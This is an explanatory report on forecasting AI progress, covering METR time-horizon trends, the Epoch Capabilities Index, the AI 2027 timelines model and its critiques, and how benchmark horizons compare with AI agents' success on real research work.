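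More recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up research at the company. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), Anthropic's scores on a capability index called the AECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's broader conclusion that progress is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. According to the same summary, METR concludes that AI's own research work is probably responsible for most of the increase.

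The comparison period already includes the rise of reasoning models. If reinforcement learning had given a single boost that was now wearing off, progress after October 2025 should have slowed. But METR had no decisive evidence about the cause, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. If AI's own research work is the cause, a straight line is the wrong shape because that cause gets stronger as models improve.

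### Lines, hyperbolas and ceilings

METR compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic trends for models released between early 2019 and March 2025. The hyperbolic trend has the form a / (t* − t), so it grows without limit as the date t approaches t*.

The exponential fitted much better than the other two. A linear trend from GPT-2's horizon of 2 seconds in February 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025 would reach half an hour in early 2022, but GPT-3.5, released that March, had a horizon of 36 seconds.

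METR made this comparison before most of the speed-up. In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI compared eight curves using the newer TH1.1 data from 2023 onwards. Epoch fitted each curve to the early models, scored its predictions for models released in the following months, then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process. The main score was the average error over the six months after the cut-off.

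On this test, a single straight line through the logarithm of the horizon did worse than separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Several curves that bend upwards also did well, so the data don't determine a precise growth rate. A straight line therefore describes 2019 to early 2025 well, but describes the years since 2023 badly unless the forecaster allows a break. But nobody could have drawn the second line before the first few reasoning models came out, and the two lines can't be used to predict when the next break will come.

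Many people expect the trend to level off eventually. The usual curve for this is the logistic, the same S-shape that METR fits to success rates, but here with time along the bottom and a ceiling K at the top. If x is the horizon that a pure exponential would give at some date, the logistic gives

h = K × x / (K + x).

While the exponential's horizon x is far below the ceiling K, the capped horizon h is almost equal to x. If x is 1 hour, a ceiling of 1,000 hours lowers the horizon by 0.1%, and a ceiling of 100,000 hours lowers it by 0.001%. Even with a ceiling of only 100 hours, a model that would otherwise have reached 10 hours reaches 9.1. METR's intervals often span a factor of two in either direction, so measurement error is much larger than any of these differences.

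Software will still fit a ceiling to the data, but the estimate will reflect noise. METR warns that small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings, and it saw no slowdown that would justify fitting one. A horizon measured near the ceiling would be informative, since the curve is at half the exponential when the exponential reaches the ceiling (x = K). Until growth slows, failing to see a ceiling is weak evidence that it is far away. A forecaster who expects one needs a reason beyond the horizon data, such as a limit on chips or money.

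### Equal ratios are not equal steps

A trend in time horizons is a trend in ability only if the time a task takes humans is a good guide to how hard it is for AI. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that, on its tasks, human time strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. It suggested that this is because models have more trouble stringing many actions together than performing any single one.

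The main exception is the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found tasks of different lengths about equally hard for AI. Their analysis of METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models, from October 2026, gives each model an ability a and each task a difficulty d, so that

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (a − d),

where p is the chance of success and β is a constant shared by all models. A second equation connects difficulty to human time: a typical task that takes people t minutes has difficulty f(log₂ t). In METR's formula f is a straight line, and in theirs it is a spline, a smooth curve made of several pieces that never slopes downwards.

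METR had already tried fitting a separate spline for each model, without success. With a shared spline, every model's results help to determine the curve's shape. The fuller version of the shared-spline approach also lets individual tasks and families of tasks be harder or easier than their length suggests, and it accounts for similarity between a model's repeated runs at the same task. If the runs were independent, as METR's formula implies, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all passes or all failures, but in the data 83% were.

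To check the result, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group using formulas fitted to the other four. Both versions of their method beat the best version of METR's formula on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which lie on the flat part of the curve. Many of these models are from the GPT-4 era.

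Where the curve is flat, a small gain in ability produces a large gain in horizon. A model with a 15-minute horizon was only slightly more likely to succeed at tasks of any given length than one with a 4-minute horizon. On METR's chart they are almost two doublings apart, about the same distance as models with 1-hour and 4-hour horizons, whose abilities differ much more. So equal distances on the chart, which represent equal ratios of human time, do not always mean equal gains in ability.

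This changes the straight line surprisingly little. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability scores to fit METR's chart, the scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and better than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's formula pools a model's results on tasks of every length, and the flat stretch is too short to distort the total much. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability over time, with somewhat misleading labels on its vertical axis.

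The labels matter for a forecast because the milestone is a task length, which in the worked example is 167 hours, or one working month. The TH1.1 suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so predicting when models will reach the milestone means assuming that f stays straight well beyond the data. The known flat stretch is 3.9 doublings wide. A second one of the same width, starting at 12 hours, would extend to the milestone, and models could cross it with very little extra ability. If the curve were instead unusually steep there, the crossing could take longer than either doubling time implies. Nguyen and Fithian consider either possible.

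Their analysis also assumes that a single number can describe each model's ability, and they did not test this against a version with several kinds of ability. They note that the time a task takes humans is a poor predictor of model success in some other areas, including questions about videos, so the assumption is supported mainly for software tasks.

Gregory Lewis makes a more general objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026). Lewis argues that AI capability has no scale on which each step means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Calling growth exponential, or a new model a big leap, requires such a scale. Progress that looks steady when the logarithm of the horizon is plotted looks explosive when the horizon itself is plotted, and no experiment shows which plot reflects the underlying ability.

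A forecaster can accept most of this objection and still extend the trend. Predicting when the horizon will reach 167 hours requires only that the horizon keep following a regular path, regardless of how much ability each increase represents. The objection weakens claims that ability itself is accelerating more, because a different choice of scale can make an acceleration appear or vanish. Checking a second measure helps a little if its scale comes from different tasks.

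### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* could not simply be an average of benchmark scores, because few models have taken all the same tests and some tests are much harder than others. Epoch uses item response theory, as Liu and colleagues did for BRIDGE. On a benchmark with difficulty D and slope s, a model with capability C should score

σ(s × (C − D)),

where σ is the S-shaped function from METR's formula. The slope sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A fitting program chooses all these numbers together to match the scores that models have actually achieved.

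The method can place two models on one scale even if they have no benchmark in common, as may be the case for a model from 2023 and one from 2026. Other models will have been tested on benchmarks from both sets, and their results link the two. However, the method estimates model scores and benchmark difficulties together, so a new model's results can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, and with it the scores of models tested on that benchmark earlier.

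The predictions would not change if Epoch added 10 to every capability and every difficulty, or if it stretched the scale and shrank the slopes to match. Epoch therefore has to fix two points, and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Lee reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

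A steady rise in the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. To see whether the horizon shows the same acceleration, Epoch AI ran its eight-curve comparison on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems. There was strong evidence of acceleration, relative to a single straight line from 2023, in the ECI, the horizon and the mathematics index. The pair of lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models again fit all three best.

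Progress on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fit it best. Epoch suggests this may be because the benchmark allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. If so, the result supports the view that reinforcement learning drove the speed-up elsewhere. But Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change.

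The ECI and the time horizon both show the trend speeding up, which makes it less likely that the faster trend comes from METR's small number of long tasks or its guesses about how long people would need for them. The ECI uses no human times and draws on many benchmarks made by others, so those errors would not produce the same acceleration in both.

The ECI and the horizon describe largely the same models, so some errors could affect both. The three measures that accelerated lean towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and companies have deliberately trained models on such tasks. If progress has been slower elsewhere, neither the ECI nor the horizon would show it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the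 standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

A single index hides differences even among checkable subjects. Epoch also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra leads the overall index and, according to Lee, has a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering, the subject closest to METR's tasks, it scores 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. These gaps are small next to the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so treating capability as a single ability is still a fair approximation for following progress over years, though a poor way to rank this month's models.

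An ECI score also isn't measured in units of work, so a forecaster who extends the trend to 180 can't tell from the index whether a model with that score could do a month-long project. Forecasting when a model could do one requires converting ECI scores into time horizons, and that conversion again depends on METR's figures for how long tasks take people.

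## Faster-than-exponential curves and the AI 2027 forecast

A straight line on METR's chart means that every doubling of the time horizon takes equally long. Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the last, so that the line bends upwards until it is vertical. The forecast published with *AI 2027* gave this possibility a weight of 40 to 45%. The argument for it relies mostly on reasoning about tasks far longer than any in METR's suite, and small changes in how sharply the line bends can move the forecast by years.

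### Infinitely many doublings in 40 months

Suppose the next doubling takes T months, and each later doubling takes a fraction r of the time of the one before. Then n doublings take

S = T + Tr + Tr² + … + Tr^(n−1).

Multiplying both sides by r and subtracting the result removes every term except the first and a new last one, leaving S − rS = T − Tr^n. So

S = T × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r).

If r is below 1, r^n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the total approaches T / (1 − r). With T = 4 months and r = 0.9, the limit is 4 / 0.1 = 40 months. This curve therefore reaches any milestone within 40 months, however many doublings it requires.

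Writing t* for T / (1 − r), the horizon after t months is

h = h₀ / (1 − t/t*)^k, where k = ln 2 / ln(1/r).

For r = 0.9, k is about 6.6. After 20 months the horizon is 96 times its starting value, compared with 32 times for an exponential that starts at the same pace. After 36 months it is almost 4 million times, compared with 512. The hyperbola that METR tested in 2025 is the special case r = 0.5, so its poor fit is evidence against a much sharper bend than the one for r = 0.9.

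The table starts from a one-hour horizon with T = 4 and shows the months needed to reach three milestones.

| r | One working month (167 hours) | Ten working years (20,000 hours) | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| 0.85 | 19 | 24 | 27 |
| 0.90 | 22 | 31 | 40 |
| 0.92 | 23 | 35 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 25 | 42 | 80 |
| 0.99 | 29 | 54 | 400 |
| 1 (exponential) | 30 | 57 | never |

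The bend mostly affects when the curve reaches very long horizons, and hardly changes when it reaches one working month. Early data are too imprecise to determine how sharply the curve bends. After five doublings, the curves for r = 0.90 and r = 0.92 are only about three weeks apart, far less than the error in METR's measurements, yet they reach infinity ten months apart.

Fits to real data are just as unstable. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR* fitted a family of such curves to METR's horizons. Raising one parameter from 1 to 5 moved the predicted date of an infinite horizon from November 2025 to December 2027. By early December 2026, the first three of the five predicted dates had passed, the third on 15 November, but the longest horizon METR had measured was about one working week.

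### Would a superhuman AI have an infinite horizon?

Kwa and colleagues sketched the main argument for an upward bend in METR's original paper. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025 in answer to a physicist who blogs as titotal, develops it further. In steps, it runs:

1. Developers will eventually build an AI that matches or beats expert programmers on tasks of every length.
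2. No task is long enough to push that AI's success rate below 50% (or 80%), so its horizon is infinite.
3. Developers will get there at a finite date, using a finite amount of effective compute.
4. An exponential trend is still finite at every finite date.

The horizon must therefore grow faster than exponentially at some stage. The statement about exponentials is simple mathematics, and the prediction that superhuman programmers will exist assumes only that people are far from the limit of coding ability. One reader of the response thought it more likely than not that such programmers would require another technological breakthrough, but that affects when they arrive more than whether they do.

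The step from a "superhuman" horizon to an "infinite" one is weaker. In METR's formula the odds of success are (h/t)^β, which fall towards zero as tasks get longer if the slope β is positive, so the horizon is finite unless the curve goes completely flat or the formula stops applying. Eli Lifland, an *AI 2027* forecaster, expects the curves to flatten as models get better at long tasks, but acknowledged in a podcast interview (AXRP's *50*, 2026) that this might not be happening yet.

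The AI Futures Project thinks a superhuman AI's success rate would probably either rise with task length or level off above 80%. One reason is that its definition of the horizon gives the AI as much time as a person would need, and computing power to match, so the AI gets more of both on longer tasks. The group also imagines human programmers running 100 times faster. If a programmer has a 2% chance of completing some task in the normal time and can recognise success, at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. But Nguyen and Fithian found that today's models tend to pass or fail all their repeated runs at a task, so their attempts are not independent.

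A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that a superhuman AI needs only a horizon longer than one person's working life. Ordinary exponential growth can reach that. Forty years of work is 80,000 hours, which is 12.7 doublings from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. Those doublings would take a little over seven years at 7 months each, or just under four years at 3.6 months each. On this view, growth need not be faster than exponential, and superhuman AI might still arrive fairly soon.

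Much of this disagreement is about what the horizon measures. METR measures how often a model succeeds, without comparing that to how often people do. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes using the longest task length at which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. This measure doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. It can also become infinite without perfect performance, if a model's success rate stays above people's at every task length. Because people also fail many long tasks, this is much easier to achieve than a success rate that doesn't fall as tasks get longer.

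### When the bend would start

An infinite horizon at the end of the curve does not determine its shape over the next few years, because growth could stay almost exponential until just before the end. The AI Futures Project considers such a sudden change unlikely and supports this view with a separate argument about skills.

Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes more of what the group calls long-horizon agency, which means breaking a project into parts, noticing mistakes, and revising the plan when a part fails. The same few skills apply at every level of a large project, so improving them should help with many long tasks. AI Futures Project's *Beyond the Last Horizon* adds that people show little sign of having a horizon, since a good programmer can write both short and long programs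 and a poor one can write neither.

The comparison with people may not apply to AI. *Timelines Forecast*, the timelines supplement to *AI 2027* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), noted that AI had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning. It also allowed for slower-than-exponential growth, which could happen if each longer horizon needed a great deal of training on tasks of that length. A LessWrong commenter on *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* asked how anyone could know that tasks of 12 or 48 hours don't require kinds of internal representation that current models lack.

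Lifland tried to quantify the intuition by estimating how hard various jumps in horizon would be, without looking at what the estimates implied for r. Comparing the jump from 1 to 4 hours with the jump from 1 to 4 weeks gave an r of about 0.93, while comparing 1 to 4 weeks with 1 to 4 years gave about 0.7. If these guesses are right, no single value of r fits the whole curve, which bends gently at first and sharply later. Lifland expects a substantial bend to begin between horizons of weeks and months, which is roughly where measurement now stops.

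Past data do little to settle whether growth is superexponential. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* judges that the 50% horizon is already well into superexponential growth. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent pace to the expansion of reinforcement learning and expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027. The AI Futures Project treats the apparent speed-up as weak evidence and relies on the conceptual arguments. Those arguments make it plausible that growth will eventually become superexponential, but they don't establish when. Even so, Lifland's confidence in superexponential growth rose from 45% in April 2025 to about 90% by the time of the AXRP interview. His values for r vary widely, and some are so close to 1 that the difference from exponential growth would matter little in practice.

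### How the AI 2027 forecast worked

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when a leading company would have a superhuman coder. Their simpler method extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon to the level they judged sufficient. The table gives their central estimates, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon at the start | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | same |
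| Exponential growth | 45% | 50% |
| Superexponential, each doubling 10% shorter | 45% | 40% |
| Subexponential, each doubling 10% longer | 10% | 10% |
| Horizon needed | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | same |
| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | same |

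The starting horizon was Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and the doubling time was a compromise between METR's long-run trend and faster recent ones. All the horizons are measured in working time.

Lifland thought an AI that could reliably do six-month projects at an AI company would be enough. The ten-year figure allows for METR's tasks being easier than real projects, partly because they give clear feedback, and for METR's human testers being slower than a company's best engineers. Jurkovic thought even a one-month horizon might let AI do much of the research with a little human help.

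With central values, Lifland's target is 16.3 doublings away. Reaching it takes 73 months if every doubling takes 4.5 months (exponential growth), or 37 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last (superexponential growth). Jurkovic's target is 9.9 doublings away, which takes 45 months on the exponential curve and 29 on the superexponential. Lifland's target is more than 80 times Jurkovic's, but on the superexponential curve it takes only about eight months longer to reach.

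These are months of progress at the 2024 rate. The model then shortened them, on the assumption that AI would increasingly speed up its own development. Lifland's central guess was that a superhuman coder would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 8.5. Algorithms accounted for half of all progress in the model and compute for the rest, so overall progress would be 4.75 times as fast by the time the superhuman coder arrived. Because of this feedback, even the "exponential" runs were superexponential in calendar time.

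The program repeatedly drew a value for each uncertain input from its range and calculated a date. Both forecasters' medians fell in 2027, with 80% intervals of 2025 to 2039 for Lifland and 2025 to 2033 for Jurkovic. After considering factors outside the model, Lifland gave a median of 2030 and Jurkovic gave 2028. Lifland put more weight on a second method, which started from a forecast of when AI would master RE-Bench and added time for the remaining gaps between benchmark tasks and real work. Lifland got a median of December 2028 from this method, and professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch got 2032.

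### titotal's critique and the replies

titotal published the critique in June 2025, after working through the model's code. The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, and in December it accepted several points while defending the basic approach.

titotal's central complaint was that the forecasters had given heavy weight to an unusual curve with little justification. One of their arguments, in a footnote, was that companies had shortened the delay between finishing a model and releasing it. titotal pointed out that this supports the opposite conclusion. If older models sat unreleased for longer, they existed earlier than their release dates suggest, so the same progress took more time. The forecasters withdrew the argument and called the rest of their reasoning underdeveloped. But they did not give up the curve, and said that on reflection 45% had been too low.

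A second objection is that the formula T / (1 − r) does not contain the starting horizon. With T = 4.5 months and r = 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whether the models of 2025 could do 15-minute tasks or 15-nanosecond ones. titotal took this as a sign that the model was broken. The AI Futures Project replied that changing only the starting horizon misuses the curve, because each doubling time applies to a particular level of ability. A lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling, which delays the whole curve. There are about 36 doublings between 15 nanoseconds and 15 minutes. Extending the curve backwards at r = 0.9 gives over 16 years for the first of these doublings and about 160 years for all 36, followed by the original 45 months.

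This answers the thought experiment but leaves a practical weakness, because the date in the superexponential runs depends mainly on T and r, and the forecasters had fixed r at 0.9, with no uncertainty. Lifland had already given r a range in a May 2025 update, prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson. The update also made superexponential growth more likely to begin as the horizon lengthened, with a 25% chance that it applied from the start. The group kept the same type of curve in its later model, with a central value of 0.92 for r.

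titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it reproduced the past. The superexponential version fitted METR's earlier measurements poorly, and the model implied that AI assistance had once slowed research down, which made no sense. The cause was a programming error. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code set the speed-up in algorithmic progress at the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to apply the geometric mean only to the part above 1, giving 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. Correcting the error moved the median nine months later.

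It also reversed the comparison with past data, so that the superexponential curve fitted well and the exponential one worse. The AI Futures Project admits that the good fit was largely luck, since nobody had checked it before publication, so the fit adds little support for the curve. titotal had also shown that many different curves fit METR's data and give very different forecasts, and the group agreed.

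A graph in *AI 2027* caused a separate dispute. It showed the horizon rising along a curve that readers could easily take for the forecasting model's output, but the forecasters had drawn it separately, intending each doubling to take 15% less time than the last instead of 10%. They later found that the graph's code was also wrong. They apologised, but pointed out that their curve was higher in 2025 than the model's typical path. Their comparisons of new AI models with the curve were therefore a harder test of the forecast than comparisons with that path would have been.

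On smaller points, the group conceded that the RE-Bench step in the second method served little purpose, and later dropped it. It thought adding uncertainty to the starting horizon would change little. It rejected the complaint that the model had too many parts for so little data, arguing that forecasters who leave a factor out adjust for it by intuition anyway.

The corrections suggested by titotal and Johnson, along with a few minor ones from the group itself, moved Lifland's median in the horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The largest change in the May update, a shift of 13 months, came from modelling the diminishing returns to research effort more carefully, rather than from any change to the curve.

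titotal's broader conclusion was that nobody should base life decisions on a model with so little empirical or theoretical support. Lifland answered that people can't avoid betting on a date. Someone who spends three years at law school is assuming that AI won't make the degree worthless soon afterwards, whether or not they put a number on it. That is a good reason to make a forecast, but it doesn't make this particular curve more likely to be right. In December 2025, the forecasters added a disclaimer to *Timelines Forecast* saying that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

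## From benchmark horizon to real work

The *AI 2027* forecasters chose target horizons that differed by a factor of more than 80, partly because they had to guess how much harder real projects are than METR's tasks. Companies have since begun to publish how often AI agents succeed at tasks their own researchers give them. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents finished, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model of that autumn, has a 50% horizon of about one working week on METR's tasks. A forecast of when AI could take over a job depends on the size of this gap between METR's tasks and real work, and on whether it is growing.

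### What a suite task leaves out

METR bases its human task times on newcomers, who lack the knowledge of earlier conversations and unwritten rules that experienced employees can draw on. METR notes that an 8-hour horizon may therefore cover far less than an experienced employee does in a day.

Suite tasks also have clear goals that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and produce results that no program can score. Automatic scoring also makes the benchmark easier because companies can use any task that has it to train models by reinforcement learning. METR notes that a benchmark designer would have to build more realistic training tasks than the AI companies do to avoid overestimating real-world performance, which is hard.

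None of the tasks in the suites up to early 2026 involved working back and forth with a person. The measurements therefore don't show whether an AI with a three-year horizon could complete a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or could do the whole job alone.

Whether delegating a task to an agent saves time depends on how long the result takes to check, as well as on the agent's success rate. Suppose a task takes a researcher 120 minutes, an agent succeeds 46% of the time, and the researcher does the task by hand whenever the agent fails. If writing the request and checking the result take 20 minutes, the average total time is 20 + 0.54 × 120, or about 85 minutes, so delegation saves about 35 minutes. If they take 90 minutes, the average is about 155 minutes and delegation wastes time. METR thinks some work that is hard to check and where mistakes have serious consequences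 needs a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth automating.

For the same reason, doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that AI can take over. Even if a better model needs help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

### Messier tasks and other kinds of work

METR's original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks, those with more of the complications of ordinary work. In a follow-up, agents scored substantially lower when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. A code change can pass every test and still be unusable, for example because colleagues cannot understand or maintain it.

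Horizons also differ between fields. METR found that they were about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 2 minutes for making coffee in the physical world. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

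Horizons in these other fields also grew exponentially. If the doubling time is the same as in software, a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind. That is a lag of three to four years at 7 months per doubling, or one and a half to two years at 3.6 months.

This conversion assumes that task length predicts success in the new field, which is not always true. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, even though price should roughly track an engineer's hours. The METR researcher who reports this result has no explanation for it.

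### Tests of judgment

AI research includes work with no answer key, such as choosing which question to study. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers two tests of such work. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers graded them. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

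METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Forecasters can't extrapolate from these grades because they have no scale, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

METR has seen the same contrast in individual models. In its June evaluation, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 solved some of 38 especially hard software tasks that no public model it had tested could solve. But on a more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR (2026) considered the model's successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but still thought it unlikely that it could fully automate AI research.

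*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* tested agents on two unpublished AI papers, so the agents could not have seen the answers. The researchers behind the papers wrote down their main research questions, and the agents had thousands of dollars' worth of model access to investigate them. The study concluded that agents can't yet do this kind of research, though two papers are a small sample.

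### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes how the company measures success on real work. An AI classifier judges whether coding agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and leaves out those with an uncertain outcome. This exclusion may make the agents look better than they are if the tasks with clear outcomes are also easier.

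OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), has figures up to October. The first two rows of the table below show the unassisted success rates given in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The other rows show rough horizons calculated from those rates with METR's formula, in which the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β, where h is the horizon.

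| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The conversion treats every task in a group as having the group's geometric mean length, 2.8 hours for the first group and 5.7 for the second. In October, the odds of success were 0.85 for the first group and 0.54 for the second. Doubling the length therefore divided the odds by 1.58, which gives β = 0.66 and h = 2.2 hours.

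The 50% horizon is fairly close to the data, but the 80% horizon is an extrapolation to tasks about ten times shorter than those in the first group. The 80% horizon grew slowly because success rose proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve from β = 1.0 to 0.66. METR has warned that improvement on hard tasks can hold down the 80% horizon in this way.

OpenAI's success rates also vary widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model), according to Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half...*. The overall success rate can therefore change with the mix of work, even if no agent improves. If a company's agents did only these two kinds of work, raising the share of training-run checks from 10% to 39% would lift the overall success rate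 from 30% to 46%.

The mix of tasks at OpenAI changed between March and October, so some of the measured improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. The change could also hide some improvement, because people who trust their agents more will give them harder tasks. OpenAI noted in September that researchers were increasingly handing over longer and higher-level tasks.

Another complication is that researchers often step in. Over the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so counting assisted successes gives a success rate more than twice as high as counting only unassisted ones. This helps explain how OpenAI could announce in September that it had an automated "research intern" able to handle tasks of a few days. OpenAI's definition of an intern requires only that the system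 can do well-defined tasks under human direction.

Agents with short unassisted horizons can still be valuable to researchers. When OpenAI surveyed 101 people, half said they would give up at least 40% of their team's staff in a hypothetical trade to have frontier agents for three months. Researchers still complained about the agents' research judgment. They said that people had come up with the ideas they were asked about for GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce important insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

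### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested models on a fixed set of its own work, which avoids the problem of a changing mix of tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant context and use the right tools, and staff graded the results by the standards they apply to human work. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

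In Hong's November test, no model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in an agent that has to check its own work.

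An average of 82% is a share of the points in a marking scheme, not the share of the job that the model could do. A report that earns most of the points may still need an expert to find and fix its problems. The two leading models are also roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index, the ECI, despite being 17 points apart on Epoch's work.

### Naam's comparison

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that such data discredit the best-known forecasts. He estimates 80% horizons on METR's scale from models' ECI scores, then compares them with 80% horizons based on internal data from OpenAI and Google. Google published its figures in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The table shows how many times longer the forecast or benchmark horizon is in each comparison.

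| Horizon compared with internal data | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated from the ECI for the same models | 33 times | 41 times |
| In the *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| Estimated from the ECI for the frontier on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 times | 177 times |

The bottom row implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes implied by the company's published success rates.

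Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's extended trend would predict. He concludes that the charts mislead people about AI's current abilities and its rate of progress. He does not blame the forecasters, who had no internal data when they built their models.

The top row is the best measure of the gap between benchmarks and work because it compares the same models. The gap in the bottom row is about four times as large because it compares the companies' internal results with a frontier estimate that does not match the models their staff were using.

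### How much of the gap is real?

Naam converts overall ECI scores into benchmark horizons, but the overall index may not suit software work. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra's software engineering score is two points below its overall score. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the ECI rose by 16 points while METR's 50% horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 40 hours, so each doubling of the horizon corresponded to roughly four points. Using the software score would therefore shorten the converted horizon by a factor of only about 1.4.

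The converted figures also look reasonable compared with METR's own. For OpenAI's models, a ratio of 33 implies a benchmark 80% horizon of about 6.6 hours. In its original study, METR found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. At that ratio, GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon would be 7 to 10 hours.

The weaker part of the calculation is the 80% horizon, which depends on the shape of METR's curve. One independent analysis found METR's 80% horizons about ten times too long. If that is right, the 33-fold gap shrinks to about 3-fold. The 50% horizons are a safer basis for comparison. They show a gap of about 18-fold, with 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 2.2 hours for OpenAI's delegated tasks.

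Even that gap may be partly due to a difference in units. METR counts the hours a newcomer to the project would need. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the project, each of its hours represents more work than one of METR's, and the true gap is smaller.

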